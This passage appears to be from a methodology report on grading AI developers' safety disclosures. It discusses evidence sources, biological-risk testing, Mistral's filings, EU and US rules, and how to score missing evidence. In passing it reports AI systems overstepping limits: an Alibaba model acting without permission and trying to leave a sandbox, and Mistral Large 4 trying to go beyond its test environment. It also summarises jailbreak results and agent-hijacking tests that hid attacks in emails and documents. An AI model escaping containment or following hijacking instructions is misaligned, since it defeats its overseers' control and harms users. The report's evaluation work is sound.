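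Reviewers considered real incidents as well as benchmarks in this domain. They noted that an Alibaba system had acted without permission but credited the company with handling the incident properly. One reviewer described passing the benchmarks as clearing "basic functionality", and FLI regards the benchmarks as a minimum.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

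A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it may come from how people can use the models. Two of the American models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are available only through their developers' services, where the companies can add safeguards outside the model. It would also help if a tester in another country repeated the comparison, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The results predate V4, so they are useful for choosing what to test in V4 but not for filling in its entry.

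Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests Chinese and Western models on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It scores a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards, which is useful because a weak model that never refuses may be less dangerous than a strong one that usually does. The results come out quarterly, so a rater should cite the quarter and the exact model.

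### Testing DeepSeek V4 for biological risk

Outsiders can study V4 more closely than OpenAI's testers could study GPT-5.5. FLI's survey ranks the access that companies give outside testers on five levels, from the ordinary public service up to the model's weights. OpenAI and Meta reported the third level, a model without safety training or filters, and Google reported the second, a model with the filters off. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as V4 has the fifth, but only after release, when a bad test result can no longer stop the developer from publishing the model.

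FLI's entry for GPT-5.5 describes tests that a laboratory could adapt. One has 108 short-answer questions about laboratory protocols, with results from 19 PhD scientists for comparison. Another has three questions on each of 52 protocols that experts wrote down, with results from 12 PhD scientists. An expert at the 80th percentile scores 36.4% on it, which gives a point of comparison for V4's score. The owners of some tests keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. SecureBio, which owns a set of virology questions, already works with OpenAI and Meta and might test V4 too. WMDP and LAB-Bench, which xAI and Google have used, are easier to obtain.

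V4 might refuse some questions that it could answer, so an ordinary test could underestimate its knowledge. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, whose weights are public, on dangerous tasks in biology and cyber. It told FLI that it had not done this with GPT-5.5 because it does not release that model's weights. The reason for testing gpt-oss this way also applies to V4, because anyone can fine-tune V4 to remove its refusals. A sound test would measure V4 as released and again after such fine-tuning, in a secure laboratory that publishes the scores but not the answers.

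Even a high score would leave doubt about whether the model is dangerous in practice. Google wrote in its safety report that the link between model evaluations and real-world risk is an "open question", because written tests capture practical laboratory skill poorly. A low score would be easier to interpret if the testers had tried hard to draw out the model's knowledge.

### Language, hosting and version

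The same model can give different results depending on how testers reach it and what language they use. Three choices matter most.

**Language of the prompts.** The benchmarks in FLI's index are largely in English. Chinese developers must test refusals before opening a chatbot to the public in China, presumably with mostly Chinese questions, so their models may refuse a request in Chinese but answer it in English. The reverse is also possible. Testers should ask the same questions in both languages, have a Chinese reader check the translations, and report the two scores separately.

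**Hosted service or downloaded weights.** A company that runs a chatbot can filter the model's inputs and outputs. Z.ai told FLI that its Safety Center works on safety classifiers and an online safety controller, which probably protect only people who use Z.ai's own service. A test of downloaded GLM weights would miss these protections, while a test of the service would reveal little about how the model behaves for people who run the weights themselves. Other companies host Chinese models with their own settings and may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, so the test report should name the host.

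A test covers only the version tested, so a result for GLM-5 may not hold for GLM-5.3. Google told FLI that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. A company can also update a hosted model without telling anyone, whereas a downloaded file stays the same. Testers should record the date and the model's exact name, and keep any downloaded files or a digital fingerprint of them.

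### What a test cannot show

Suppose a laboratory finds that DeepSeek's V4 gives expert-level help with a dangerous virus. The company may never have tested for this, or it may have found the same thing and released the model anyway, which would be worse. The laboratory's test would not show which had happened. A good result is just as ambiguous, because a model may refuse dangerous requests as a side effect of training against banned content, without anyone having assessed its risk.

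Tests also don't show who can stop a release or how staff may raise concerns. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for a two-week review, which suggests that somebody there can hold a model back, but a rater has to ask the company who it was. The table shows what each kind of evidence can contribute to some of FLI's indicators.

| Indicator | Company documents | Survey or right of reply | Interviews | Outside tests |
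|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Methods and results for a named model | Whether tests took place, when and on which model | Who ran them and who read the results | What the model can do, but not whether the company checked |
| Pre-deployment external testing | Names of testers and their access | A clear yes or no, as from Z.ai | Confirmation from the testers | Nothing |
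| Safety benchmarks | The company's own scores | Little | Little | The best evidence |
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | A description of the protection | Which models have it | Little | The best evidence, from trying to remove the safeguards |
| Internal monitoring and control | Occasional details, as in DeepSeek's papers on training agents | What the company logs and reviews | Whether anyone acts on the alerts | Nothing |
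| Existential safety strategy | The best evidence, since the indicator asks for a published plan | Whether an unpublished plan exists | What leaders intend | Nothing |
| Company structure | Filings and registers | Who can stop a release | Claims to check against a register | Nothing |
| Whistleblowing policy | The best evidence, if the policy is public | Terms of an unpublished policy | Whether staff know about it | Nothing |
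| Reporting culture | Little | Little, because the company is judging itself | The best evidence, from current and former staff | Nothing |
| Major incidents and response | The company's account of what happened | Plans and dates of drills | How staff handled the incident | Whether the fault is still there |

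## Small developers that publish little in any language

Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2026 index. It had no safety framework, did not reply to the survey, and had no risk tests on record for Mistral Large 3. Someone who reads Chinese can fill some of the gaps in DeepSeek's similar entry, but translation would add little to Mistral's because the company publishes mainly in English.

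One French source is Mistral chief executive Arthur Mensch's testimony to a French commission of inquiry. He claimed that Mistral's models could find the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos because of its cyber abilities. Mensch was arguing against letting Mythos scan the French army's code, so he had a reason to praise Mistral's models. If he was right, though, those models needed the cyber tests that FLI could not find.

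### Mistral's objection to the index

Mistral says the index penalises open-weight models. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argued that businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy such models and can build in the safety controls they need. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all rank above Mistral, and AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* points out that they also publish many open-weight models.

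The objection is fair for FLI's indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, where anyone who publishes weights is at a disadvantage, but it is weak for most of the others. A company with open models can still publish a framework and a whistleblowing policy, and it has more reason than others to test for biological risk before release, because it can't withdraw the weights afterward.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had decided not to answer. This is only FLI's account, but it makes it unlikely that Mistral failed to answer because of a lost email.

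### New evidence on Mistral Large 4

Mistral disclosed more about its next model, Mistral Large 4. It opened a preview on 6 October 2026, four months after FLI's cut-off, and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The table shows three new pieces of evidence.

| Source | What it adds | Code | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Cybersecurity experts, partners and state authorities red-teamed a version with less moderation before the weights came out | General claim | Who they were and what they found |
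| Release documents, as reported in the press | The model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests | Specific result, measured by Mistral | Which requests the figure covers |
| Interview with Pierre Stock, vice president of science | The model tried to go beyond its test environment, and Mistral prevented it | General claim | What it tried and how often |

The interview is in Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

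Press reports disagree about what the refusal figure measures. According to news.at, it covers requests for cyberattacks. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes it as an average over three benchmarks of harmful requests. A rater should take the definition from Mistral's model card.

The Russian article also reports that Mistral improved the preview version with three more weeks of training. The weights were released 23 days after the preview, so Mistral was probably still changing the model while outsiders tested it. A rater should ask whether those outsiders tested the final version.

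This evidence could improve Mistral's entry on external testing if the testers were independent. It doesn't help with biological risk, because the red-teaming was about cybersecurity.

### Size does not decide how much a company discloses

Mistral is small next to Google, but it raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. It could afford to write a safety framework, and companies with fewer resources have done so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, counts 12 companies with published policies, including Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, and Magic, an American start-up that develops coding models.

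Magic's policy commits it to testing for dangerous capabilities once its models pass a set score on a coding benchmark. This is evidence of a plan, but a rater would still need to find out whether Magic has run any of the tests.

Moonshot isn't among METR's 12 companies, but it has described how Kimi K3 crashed its systems during early testing. A rater could therefore say something about Moonshot's experience with its agents, but almost nothing about what would make the company delay a release.

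Cost is a poor excuse for not writing a framework, because METR offers an example modelled on the EU's Code of Practice, with a French version. Its headings include cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation and preparation for serious incidents. The French headings are good search terms for a rater looking into Mistral. A company that copied the example without naming its own tests and decision-makers would deserve little credit.

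### What outsiders can still find

| Source | What a rater can learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and licence | Test results, known weaknesses, permitted uses | The company chooses which tests to report |
| Terms of use | What customers may not do and when the company can cut them off | They don't show whether anyone checks |
| Customer and security documentation | Certificates, handling of data, contacts for incidents | Mostly about protecting computers and customer data |
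| Staff pages and author lists | Who works on safety | In a small company, one person may have several jobs |
| Job advertisements | Which safety work the company wants to start | The post may stay empty |
| Correspondence with regulators | Answers to consultations, meetings with officials, formal decisions | Mostly the company's views on the law |
| Executives' public statements | Unpublished incidents and plans | Executives rarely give methods or results |

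Security certificates need careful interpretation for open-weight models. A certificate may show that Mistral protects its servers well, but protecting the weights of Large 4 mattered only until Mistral published them.

Mistral also has an "AI Governance Hub" with material on governance and risk. The cybersecurity news site Red Hot Cyber mentions it alongside the technical documentation for Mistral Large 3. A rater should read the hub before coding any of Mistral's entries "Not found".

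### Documents that only regulators see

Developers also write safety documents for authorities in Europe and the United States, much as Chinese companies do for China's internet regulator. The main guide to these duties in the EU is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Mistral and Cohere have signed it.

| Document | Which signatories | Who receives it | What the public sees |
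|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model | All | The EU's AI Office on request; companies that build on the model get the part meant for them | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish it |
| Summary of the training data | All, under the AI Act itself | Everyone | The summary |
| Safety and security framework | Those whose models pose systemic risk | The AI Office, unredacted | A shortened version, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
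| Model report on risks and safeguards | The same | The AI Office, by the time of release | The same |
| Serious incident reports | The same | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nothing as a rule |

Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* gives 14 days as the usual deadline for sharing technical documentation after a request. Signatories have a lot of discretion over whether to publish the framework, since they can conclude that publication is not necessary.

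The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk", a legal category for the most advanced models. The Act's exemptions for openly licensed models don't apply to models in this category. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't show how the company classifies Large 4.

A rater can roughly estimate the compute used to train Large 4, since Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip managed about 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster would perform 10^25 operations in about a month. A longer training run would probably put Large 4 in the systemic-risk category.

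In that case, Mistral should have given the AI Office a framework, even though it has published none. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in the framework.

Mistral told AFP that it complies with the AI Act, but that claim is general, and a rater can't give credit for a framework that may not exist. The rater can ask Mistral whether it has sent one to the AI Office and when it will publish a summary. Anyone living in the EU can also ask the Commission for documents it holds. The Commission would probably refuse to release the framework, but its reply might confirm that it has one.

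### American state laws and smaller companies

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all place their main transparency duties on "large frontier developers", a category with a revenue threshold of 500 million dollars a year. When these companies release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold for its independent audit requirement.

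California's revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. The law covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Covered developers below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model, but not the risk summaries. Mistral's cluster would need about ten months to reach 10^26 operations, so Large 4 may fall outside the law whatever the company earns.

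Some documents stay private even for large developers. In California, these developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office, which publishes only anonymised information about the incidents each year.

A developer clearly above both thresholds may therefore be breaking the law if it has no risk report. If a smaller developer has none, the rater can conclude only that it did not volunteer one.

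### Common errors

**It is a mistake to treat one product or blog post as a whole programme.** In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that checks text and images against rules its user writes. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) reports that it returns a "yes" or "no" verdict. The release shows that Mistral builds moderation tools, but not that it uses Shieldstral in its own services or tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The October post about red-teaming likewise covers one model and mostly one kind of risk.

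A founder's opinions are not a reliable guide to company practice. Cybernews reports that when American executives warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, Mensch dismissed the argument as self-serving. FLI's reviewers had already found Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies about frontier risks. Such remarks are good evidence for FLI's indicator on whether leaders acknowledge extreme risks, but poor evidence about testing, as Stock's account of containing the model shows. Equally, a chief executive who often talks about catastrophe may run a company that tests very little.

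Reviewers can mistakenly credit a developer with someone else's controls. Since August 2026, for example, Mistral has offered its customers Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If Mistral filters the model's output, that filter is not evidence of Z.ai's safety practices. Mistral also warns that its own safeguards do not automatically protect people who run the Large 4 weights themselves. A parent company's policy should count only if it names the subsidiary or clearly applies to the whole group.

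### A minimum search

The search below takes about 15 hours, or two working days, for a developer with one flagship model. The hours are rough estimates that a rater should replace with logged times after the first few companies.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read the model card, technical report and licence, and any earlier document they refer to | 2 |
| Read the company's website in English and its home language, including terms of use, security pages and blog posts since the previous flagship | 3 |
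| Check the company's other papers and their author lists | 1.5 |
| Search for interviews, talks and testimony by executives | 2 |
| Check public registers, lists of signatories and regulators' decisions | 1.5 |
| Look for outside tests, press reports and the work of secondary analysts | 1.5 |
| Check staff pages and job advertisements | 0.5 |
| Write to the company, send a reminder and record any reply | 1 |
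| Have a second person repeat the search for each entry coded "Not found" | 2 |

The same steps will take much longer for Anthropic than for Mistral, because Anthropic publishes more. For a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, the website step should include WeChat, and the register step should include the lists of filed services.

### When to report "too little evidence to grade"

FLI's reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on governance. Some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F in that domain.

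SaferAI's study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) avoids the problem by scoring only the 12 companies that have frameworks, on 65 criteria. That works for a study of documents, but an index limited to companies with documents would omit the ones readers may most need to know about.

A rater can instead decide domain by domain. After the minimum search and a letter to the company, the rater counts the indicators in the domain that fall into either of two groups:

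1. Indicators with a specific result, or with a third party's report that is reliable enough to support a grade.
2. Indicators that concern something public by nature, such as a published framework. If the search finds no framework, the company has failed to publish one.

If fewer than half of the applicable indicators qualify, the rater reports "too little evidence to grade" for that domain. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, but the rater should fix it before the search.

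For Mistral Large 3, this rule would probably change only one of FLI's six domain grades, the F in Risk Assessment. The F in Safety Frameworks stands because all four indicators concern a published document, and Current Harms has outside benchmark scores. In Risk Assessment, only two of the six indicators are public by nature: how openly the company explains its elicitation, and whether it runs a bug bounty, which outsiders must know about to take part. Unless the AI Governance Hub or another source fills in some of the other four, that F should become "too little evidence to grade".

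The label needs a short explanation beside it, such as "Searched in English and French until 3 June 2026. The company did not answer our questions. We do not know whether it tests its models for severe risks."

Some companies would prefer this label to an F, which gives them a reason to stay silent. To limit the problem, the rater can print the unanswered questions next to the label. A customer choosing between Mistral and a competitor could then ask Mistral's sales staff the same questions, and they have more reason than its press office to find an answer.

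## What missing evidence shows, and how to score it

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported on safety disclosures for 857 models that nine Chinese AI developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety test results that it could match to the particular model for 31 releases, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Reuters covered the study on 9 October in a story that The Indian Express carried as *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

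The nine companies are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. They include all three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) index. Anyone grading these companies has to decide what 813 empty results mean and whether they should lower a company's score.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

*فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (Arab48, 2026) describes the method. The researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, with each one's release date and licence, and whether its weights were public. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results. A result counted only if it gave a figure or a substantive finding about a named model, for example on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that the company had trained the model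 to be safe, or had evaluated it, did not count. Under this rule, DeepSeek's statement on its Chinese-language page that it red-teams its models would not count.

SemiAnalysis also did not extend a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. Suppose one company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, while another releases a single model and publishes the same tests. The first has results for 12.5% of its releases and the second for 100%, although they did the same work. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank companies by their percentages. The rule still makes sense for users, because many people download the smaller versions, which may behave differently from the flagship.

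The headline figures count 31 releases with results and 813 without, which leaves 13 of the 857 releases in neither group. The developers of those 13 may have made only general claims, or published results that the researchers could not match to one version. Even if all 13 had counted as having results, the share with a result would have been only 5.1%.

The dates are incomplete too. SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity site, reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) that 16 models had results published after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Adding the nine with results at launch gives 25, six short of the total. Perhaps the researchers could not date the other six.

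Old models alone don't explain the low share. Few developers anywhere published dangerous-capability tests in 2021, but SemiAnalysis also found no published results for 93% of the reasoning models, which developers only began to release in late 2024.

The few results published at launch provide little evidence about severe risks. Only four of the nine described how safely the model behaves, and three included tests of cyber or biological capabilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of this kind. According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model with published tests that span cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

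SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish system cards or similar reports for some of their major launches, but they also release small variants and research models. Under the same counting rule, their share would probably be well above 3.6% and well below 100%. Without that count, the study can't show how far Chinese developers are behind.

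### How "not found" became "hiding"

SemiAnalysis cautioned that not finding a result in the documents it checked does not prove that no test took place. Reuters kept this caution in the summary at the top of its machine-translated French article, Baptista's *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, noting that the study assesses public disclosure, not whether companies tested their models internally.

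Some headline writers were less careful. The Russian news agency Прайм (2026) attributed to Reuters the claim that Chinese companies "hide the truth" about the safety of their models. SecurityLab ran a headline saying China had thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley.

These headlines contradict each other. Прайм's implies that Chinese developers run tests, since a company can only hide results that exist, while SecurityLab's implies that they have given up on safety. SemiAnalysis had evidence for neither claim. SecurityLab's own article says that companies may have tested internally and that China has no mandatory dangerous-capability test for frontier developers, so there was no such rule to throw out.

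Smaller errors can matter as much to a rater. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試*, describes the nine models with results at launch as "another" nine (另有), which would bring the total to 40. It also writes that no major Chinese developer has published tests on cyber, biological "or" (或) loss-of-control risks, where Reuters wrote "and". This changes a finding that no developer has covered all three risks into a claim that none has covered any, which conflicts with the three launch documents that report tests of cyber or biological capabilities.

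*研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果*, from Singapore's Zaobao, shows that a short news story can describe missing evidence accurately. It reports that researchers "did not find" (未找到) disclosures for 813 models, adds that companies may have tested internally, and mentions the lack of American figures.

China Economic Review (2026) also ran an accurate story, but its headline, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, goes slightly too far. It presents the figure as what companies publish, when the researchers know only what they found. A rater can make such errors less likely by writing the headline figure as "we found published results for 31 of 857 models", because a journalist would have to change the verb to turn that into a claim about hiding or testing.

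### What finding nothing does to a probability

A rater who finds no published test should become less confident that the company tests. How much less depends on how often companies that test also publish, and on how good the search was.

Suppose that 50 of 100 companies test their models for a certain risk, and that none of the other 50 falsely claims to. Before searching, a rater should give any one of these companies a 50% chance of being one that tests.

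If 90% of the 50 companies that test also publish, 45 publish and five are silent. The 50 companies that do not test are silent too. Only five of the 55 silent companies test, so the chance that a silent company tests is 5/55, or about 9%.

If only 20% of the testing companies publish, ten publish and 40 are silent, so testing companies make up 40 of the 90 silent companies, or 44%. If the rater's search also misses half of what companies publish, the rater finds only five of the ten. Testing companies then make up 45 of the 95 that look silent, or 47%.

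| Companies that test and publish | Published results the search finds | Chance of testing if the rater finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | 9% |
| 90% | Half | 35% |
| 20% | All | 44% |
| 20% | Half | 47% |

The same steps work for other numbers. If *q* is the chance, before the search, that a company tested, *p* the share of testing companies that publish and *f* the share of published results that the search finds, then the chance that the company tested, once the search finds nothing, is *q*(1 − *pf*) / (1 − *qpf*).

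Starting at 50% suits a rater who knows nothing about a company, but a rater usually knows something. With a publication rate of 20% and a perfect search, finding nothing lowers a starting chance of 95% only to 94%, and one of 10% only to 8%. When few companies publish, the final estimate depends mostly on the starting one.

SemiAnalysis's figures suggest this is the situation for Chinese developers, as it found a result for 3.6% of releases. If that was the chance of finding one for any given release, a starting chance of 50% would fall only to about 48%. The fall should be larger for a flagship model, because companies are more likely to publish tests of a flagship than of a small variant.

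A missing result means much more when the company normally publishes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers several other risks in detail but omits manipulation, which is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not test this model for manipulation or did not think the result worth reporting. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 has no safety section, so its omission of biological risk is much weaker evidence.

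Repeating the calculation for every indicator would be a mistake, because a single decision not to publish safety results could explain all the gaps. If a company publishes nothing on six kinds of risk, treating these as six separate pieces of evidence, each with a publication rate of 20%, would lower the estimated chance that it tests at all from 50% to 21%. If one decision explains all six gaps, the right figure is still 44%.

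The calculation also ignores whether a test result is good or bad, although companies have more reason to publish good results. Suppose half of the companies that test get a bad result, and that companies publish 30% of good results but only 10% of bad ones. Among the companies that tested and published nothing, about 56% would then have a bad result. A customer might therefore reasonably worry about a silent company even after learning that it tests.

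### Evidence that could replace the invented numbers

The starting chance that a company ran a test depends heavily on the kind of test. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their time on the tests they must submit to regulators checking content, such as political and social topics. If a chatbot appears in the internet regulator's register, a rater could reasonably start above 90% for tests of banned content, whatever the company has published.

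That figure doesn't apply to biological weapons, for which the law sets no such test. A rater should start much lower there, but above zero, because DeepSeek has reportedly run at least one evaluation of frontier risks.

Estimating how many companies test without publishing is harder, because a rater learns of an unpublished test only by accident or by asking. State institutes provide some examples, such as the mostly anonymous CAICT results in ChinAI. For companies' own tests, a rater could add two questions to the survey: "Did you test this model for this risk?" and "Did you publish the result?" Dividing the number of yes answers to the second question by the number to the first gives a publication rate. This rate will probably be too high, because companies that answer surveys are likely to be more open than those that don't.

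Two people searching separately can estimate how much they missed. Suppose the first finds 12 relevant documents on a company and the second finds ten, including six of the first searcher's 12. The second searcher probably found about half of what exists, and since that was ten documents, there should be about 20 in total. Together the two have found 16, or 80%. The true share is probably lower, because both searchers tend to find the same prominent documents and miss the same obscure ones.

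Obscure documents can hold important results. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that a statistic "buried" in DeepSeek's technical papers puts its model's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. A reviewer who missed it would wrongly record that DeepSeek had not disclosed this weakness.

A rater also has to allow for late publication. FLI stopped collecting evidence about 41 days after DeepSeek released V4. SemiAnalysis found a median delay of 42 days among models with late results, so about half of those results would have missed a cut-off like FLI's.

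### How reviewers read missing evidence on whistleblowing

FLI's reviewers had little whistleblowing evidence on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw too little to evaluate, while others pointed out that no retaliation had been reported. All three companies received an F for governance, which amounts to treating the missing evidence as evidence of bad practice.

Each of these readings can be right for a different indicator. FLI's indicator on the transparency of whistleblowing policies concerns a public document, so a low mark is correct if a thorough search finds none, but it doesn't show that staff have no policy. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs "have no whistleblower policies", but when a company publishes few internal documents, an outsider can usually establish only that no policy is public.

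The calculation above also applies to how a company treats people who raise concerns. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has retaliated against someone. If only one case in ten would become public, the lack of reports lowers this chance to 18%. If six in ten would become public, it falls to 9%. For a company with no known reporting channel and few foreign contacts, the share that would become public is probably closer to one in ten, so the lack of reports about DeepSeek deserves almost no weight and should neither raise nor lower its grade.

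For Z.ai, a reviewer could also have gone back to the company's earlier survey answers on whistleblowing, which it had told FLI were unchanged.

FLI could have avoided some of this disagreement by telling reviewers beforehand how to treat an empty entry. Without that instruction, a reviewer who withholds judgement and one who penalises silence can grade the same sheet differently.

### Three ways to score an empty entry

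In a domain with six indicators, each scored from 0 to 4, a rater might grade two at 3.0 and find no evidence on the other four.

If the rater counts each missing indicator as zero, the company's average is 6/6, or 1.0. If the rater leaves out the missing indicators, the average is 6/2, or 3.0. The rater can also report bounds, the lowest and highest averages the company could have. The lowest assumes that all four missing indicators deserve 0, which gives 1.0. The highest assumes that they all deserve 4, which gives 22/6, or 3.67.

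The rater does not know enough to tell which rule is fair. If the company does equally good work on all six indicators, leaving out the four with no evidence gives the right score, and counting them as zeros understates its practice by two points. If it does nothing on those four, counting them as zeros is right, and leaving them out overstates its practice by two points. The bounds contain the true score in both cases, but they cover two thirds of the scale.

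The rules also give companies different incentives to disclose. The table shows what happens if the company fills one of the four gaps, either with a mediocre test (scored 2.0) or by admitting that it does nothing (scored 0).

| Rule | Before | After disclosing a test worth 2.0 | After admitting a practice worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count gaps as zero | 1.0 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Leave gaps out | 3.0 | 2.67 | 2.0 |
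| Report bounds | 1.0 to 3.67 | 1.33 to 3.33 | 1.0 to 3.0 |

Counting gaps as zeros raises a company's score when it discloses anything of value. An admission doesn't lower the score, but it doesn't raise it either, so Z.ai gained nothing by answering "no" on outside testing. Leaving gaps out lowers the score for every disclosure that rates below the company's current average. A company with two strong results would do best to publish those two and stop, so this rule is the worst of the three for an index meant to get companies to disclose more.

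Publishing a mediocre test result raises a company's lower bound and reduces its upper bound. An admission reduces only the upper bound, so a company that cares about its upper bound would rather stay silent. Bounds also make companies hard to rank, since one with a range of 1.0 to 3.67 could be above or below most others. The range is accurate, but many readers will want one number, and a newspaper may print whichever end suits its story.

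A rater could also fill each gap with an expected score from the probability calculation. If a company that tests would earn 3.0 and one that does not would earn 0, a 44% chance of testing is worth 1.33 on each missing indicator. The company's average becomes 1.89, or 1.18 if the chance is 9%. These averages are less precise than they look, because most of the difference between them comes from an assumption about how often companies publish. With the 44% chance, a company that does no testing would also get 1.33 points for each indicator on which it publishes nothing.

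Raters still need a minimum amount of evidence under any of these rules. The company in the example has evidence on two of six indicators, which is below the previous section's threshold of half, so the rater would report "too little evidence to grade" beside the bounds.

### Whether silence should lower a grade

People who would penalise silence argue that outsiders cannot rely on safety work they can't see. A hospital choosing a model needs to know whether somebody has tested it, and a test in a company's private files does not help the hospital decide. Publication also lets other researchers find mistakes in a test. The company could often supply the missing information in one page, whereas outsiders might spend weeks searching and still not know.

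This argument also has an economic version. If readers judge silent companies harshly, a company with good results has a reason to publish them. The remaining silent companies then look worse on average, so the next best one publishes too, until only those with something bad to report stay silent. Judging silence leniently removes this pressure. The reasoning holds only if publishing has few drawbacks for the company and readers notice the results and can check them. Language barriers make readers less likely to notice, and publishing may hurt companies in China if, as Sarah Sun suggests, regulators and investors react badly to a model that looks risky.

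The opposing view is that a safety grade should not depend on a company's language or its country's legal customs. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and they do not require developers to publish assessments of what their models can do. A company can follow all of these rules, send its test results to the regulator and still appear silent in an English-language index. The law also sometimes restricts publication, as with unpatched software vulnerabilities. On this view, a low grade for DeepSeek partly reflects where the company is based.

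This objection holds for some indicators but doesn't excuse most of the gaps. Z.ai works under the same laws as DeepSeek, yet the results it published when it launched GLM-5.3 came closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation than those for any other Chinese model in SemiAnalysis's study. Alibaba has admitted that its model tried to leave a sandbox. Chinese developers can evidently publish unfavourable or sensitive findings legally. Lack of disclosure isn't only a Chinese problem, since Mistral, which publishes in English, scores lowest in FLI's index.

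A rater can apply both arguments, depending on what the grade is for. Missing evidence should lower a grade meant to help customers decide how much to rely on a model, because they have less evidence to go on. If the grade describes how careful the company is, missing evidence should usually widen the range of possible grades without shifting it much.

Before penalising a gap, even in the customer's version, the rater should check that the company could lawfully have published the information, that somebody searched for it in the company's own language, and that the company had a chance to reply. If another company under the same laws has published something similar, that is good evidence that the law did not prevent publication. If all three conditions hold, a low grade for disclosure is hard to dispute.

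### Separate scores for disclosure and practice

In its technical reports, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already separates what a developer has published from how its model behaves. Its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has a heading for the developer's own results on agent security, where CAISI notes that the developer "did not self-report" any. Below that, CAISI reports its own tests. Its staff tried to hijack agents with 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's task.

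A safety index could do the same for each domain. The disclosure score would be the share of applicable indicators on which the company has given a specific answer, including a clear "no". The practice score would be the average grade on the indicators with enough evidence, reported with the bounds. In the six-indicator example, the company's disclosure score is 2/6, or 33%, and its practice range is 1.0 to 3.67. If it admits that it does nothing on a third indicator, its disclosure score rises to 50%, which rewards its honesty, but the top of its practice range falls to 3.0 because it gets no credit for safety work it doesn't do.

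FLI's indicator on outside testing before release shows how this would separate companies that now have the same grade:

| Company and release | Disclosure | Practice | Confidence in the practice entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Credit for a clear answer | 0, because it commissioned no test | Medium, because its answer may concern an older model |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No credit | Unknown | None |
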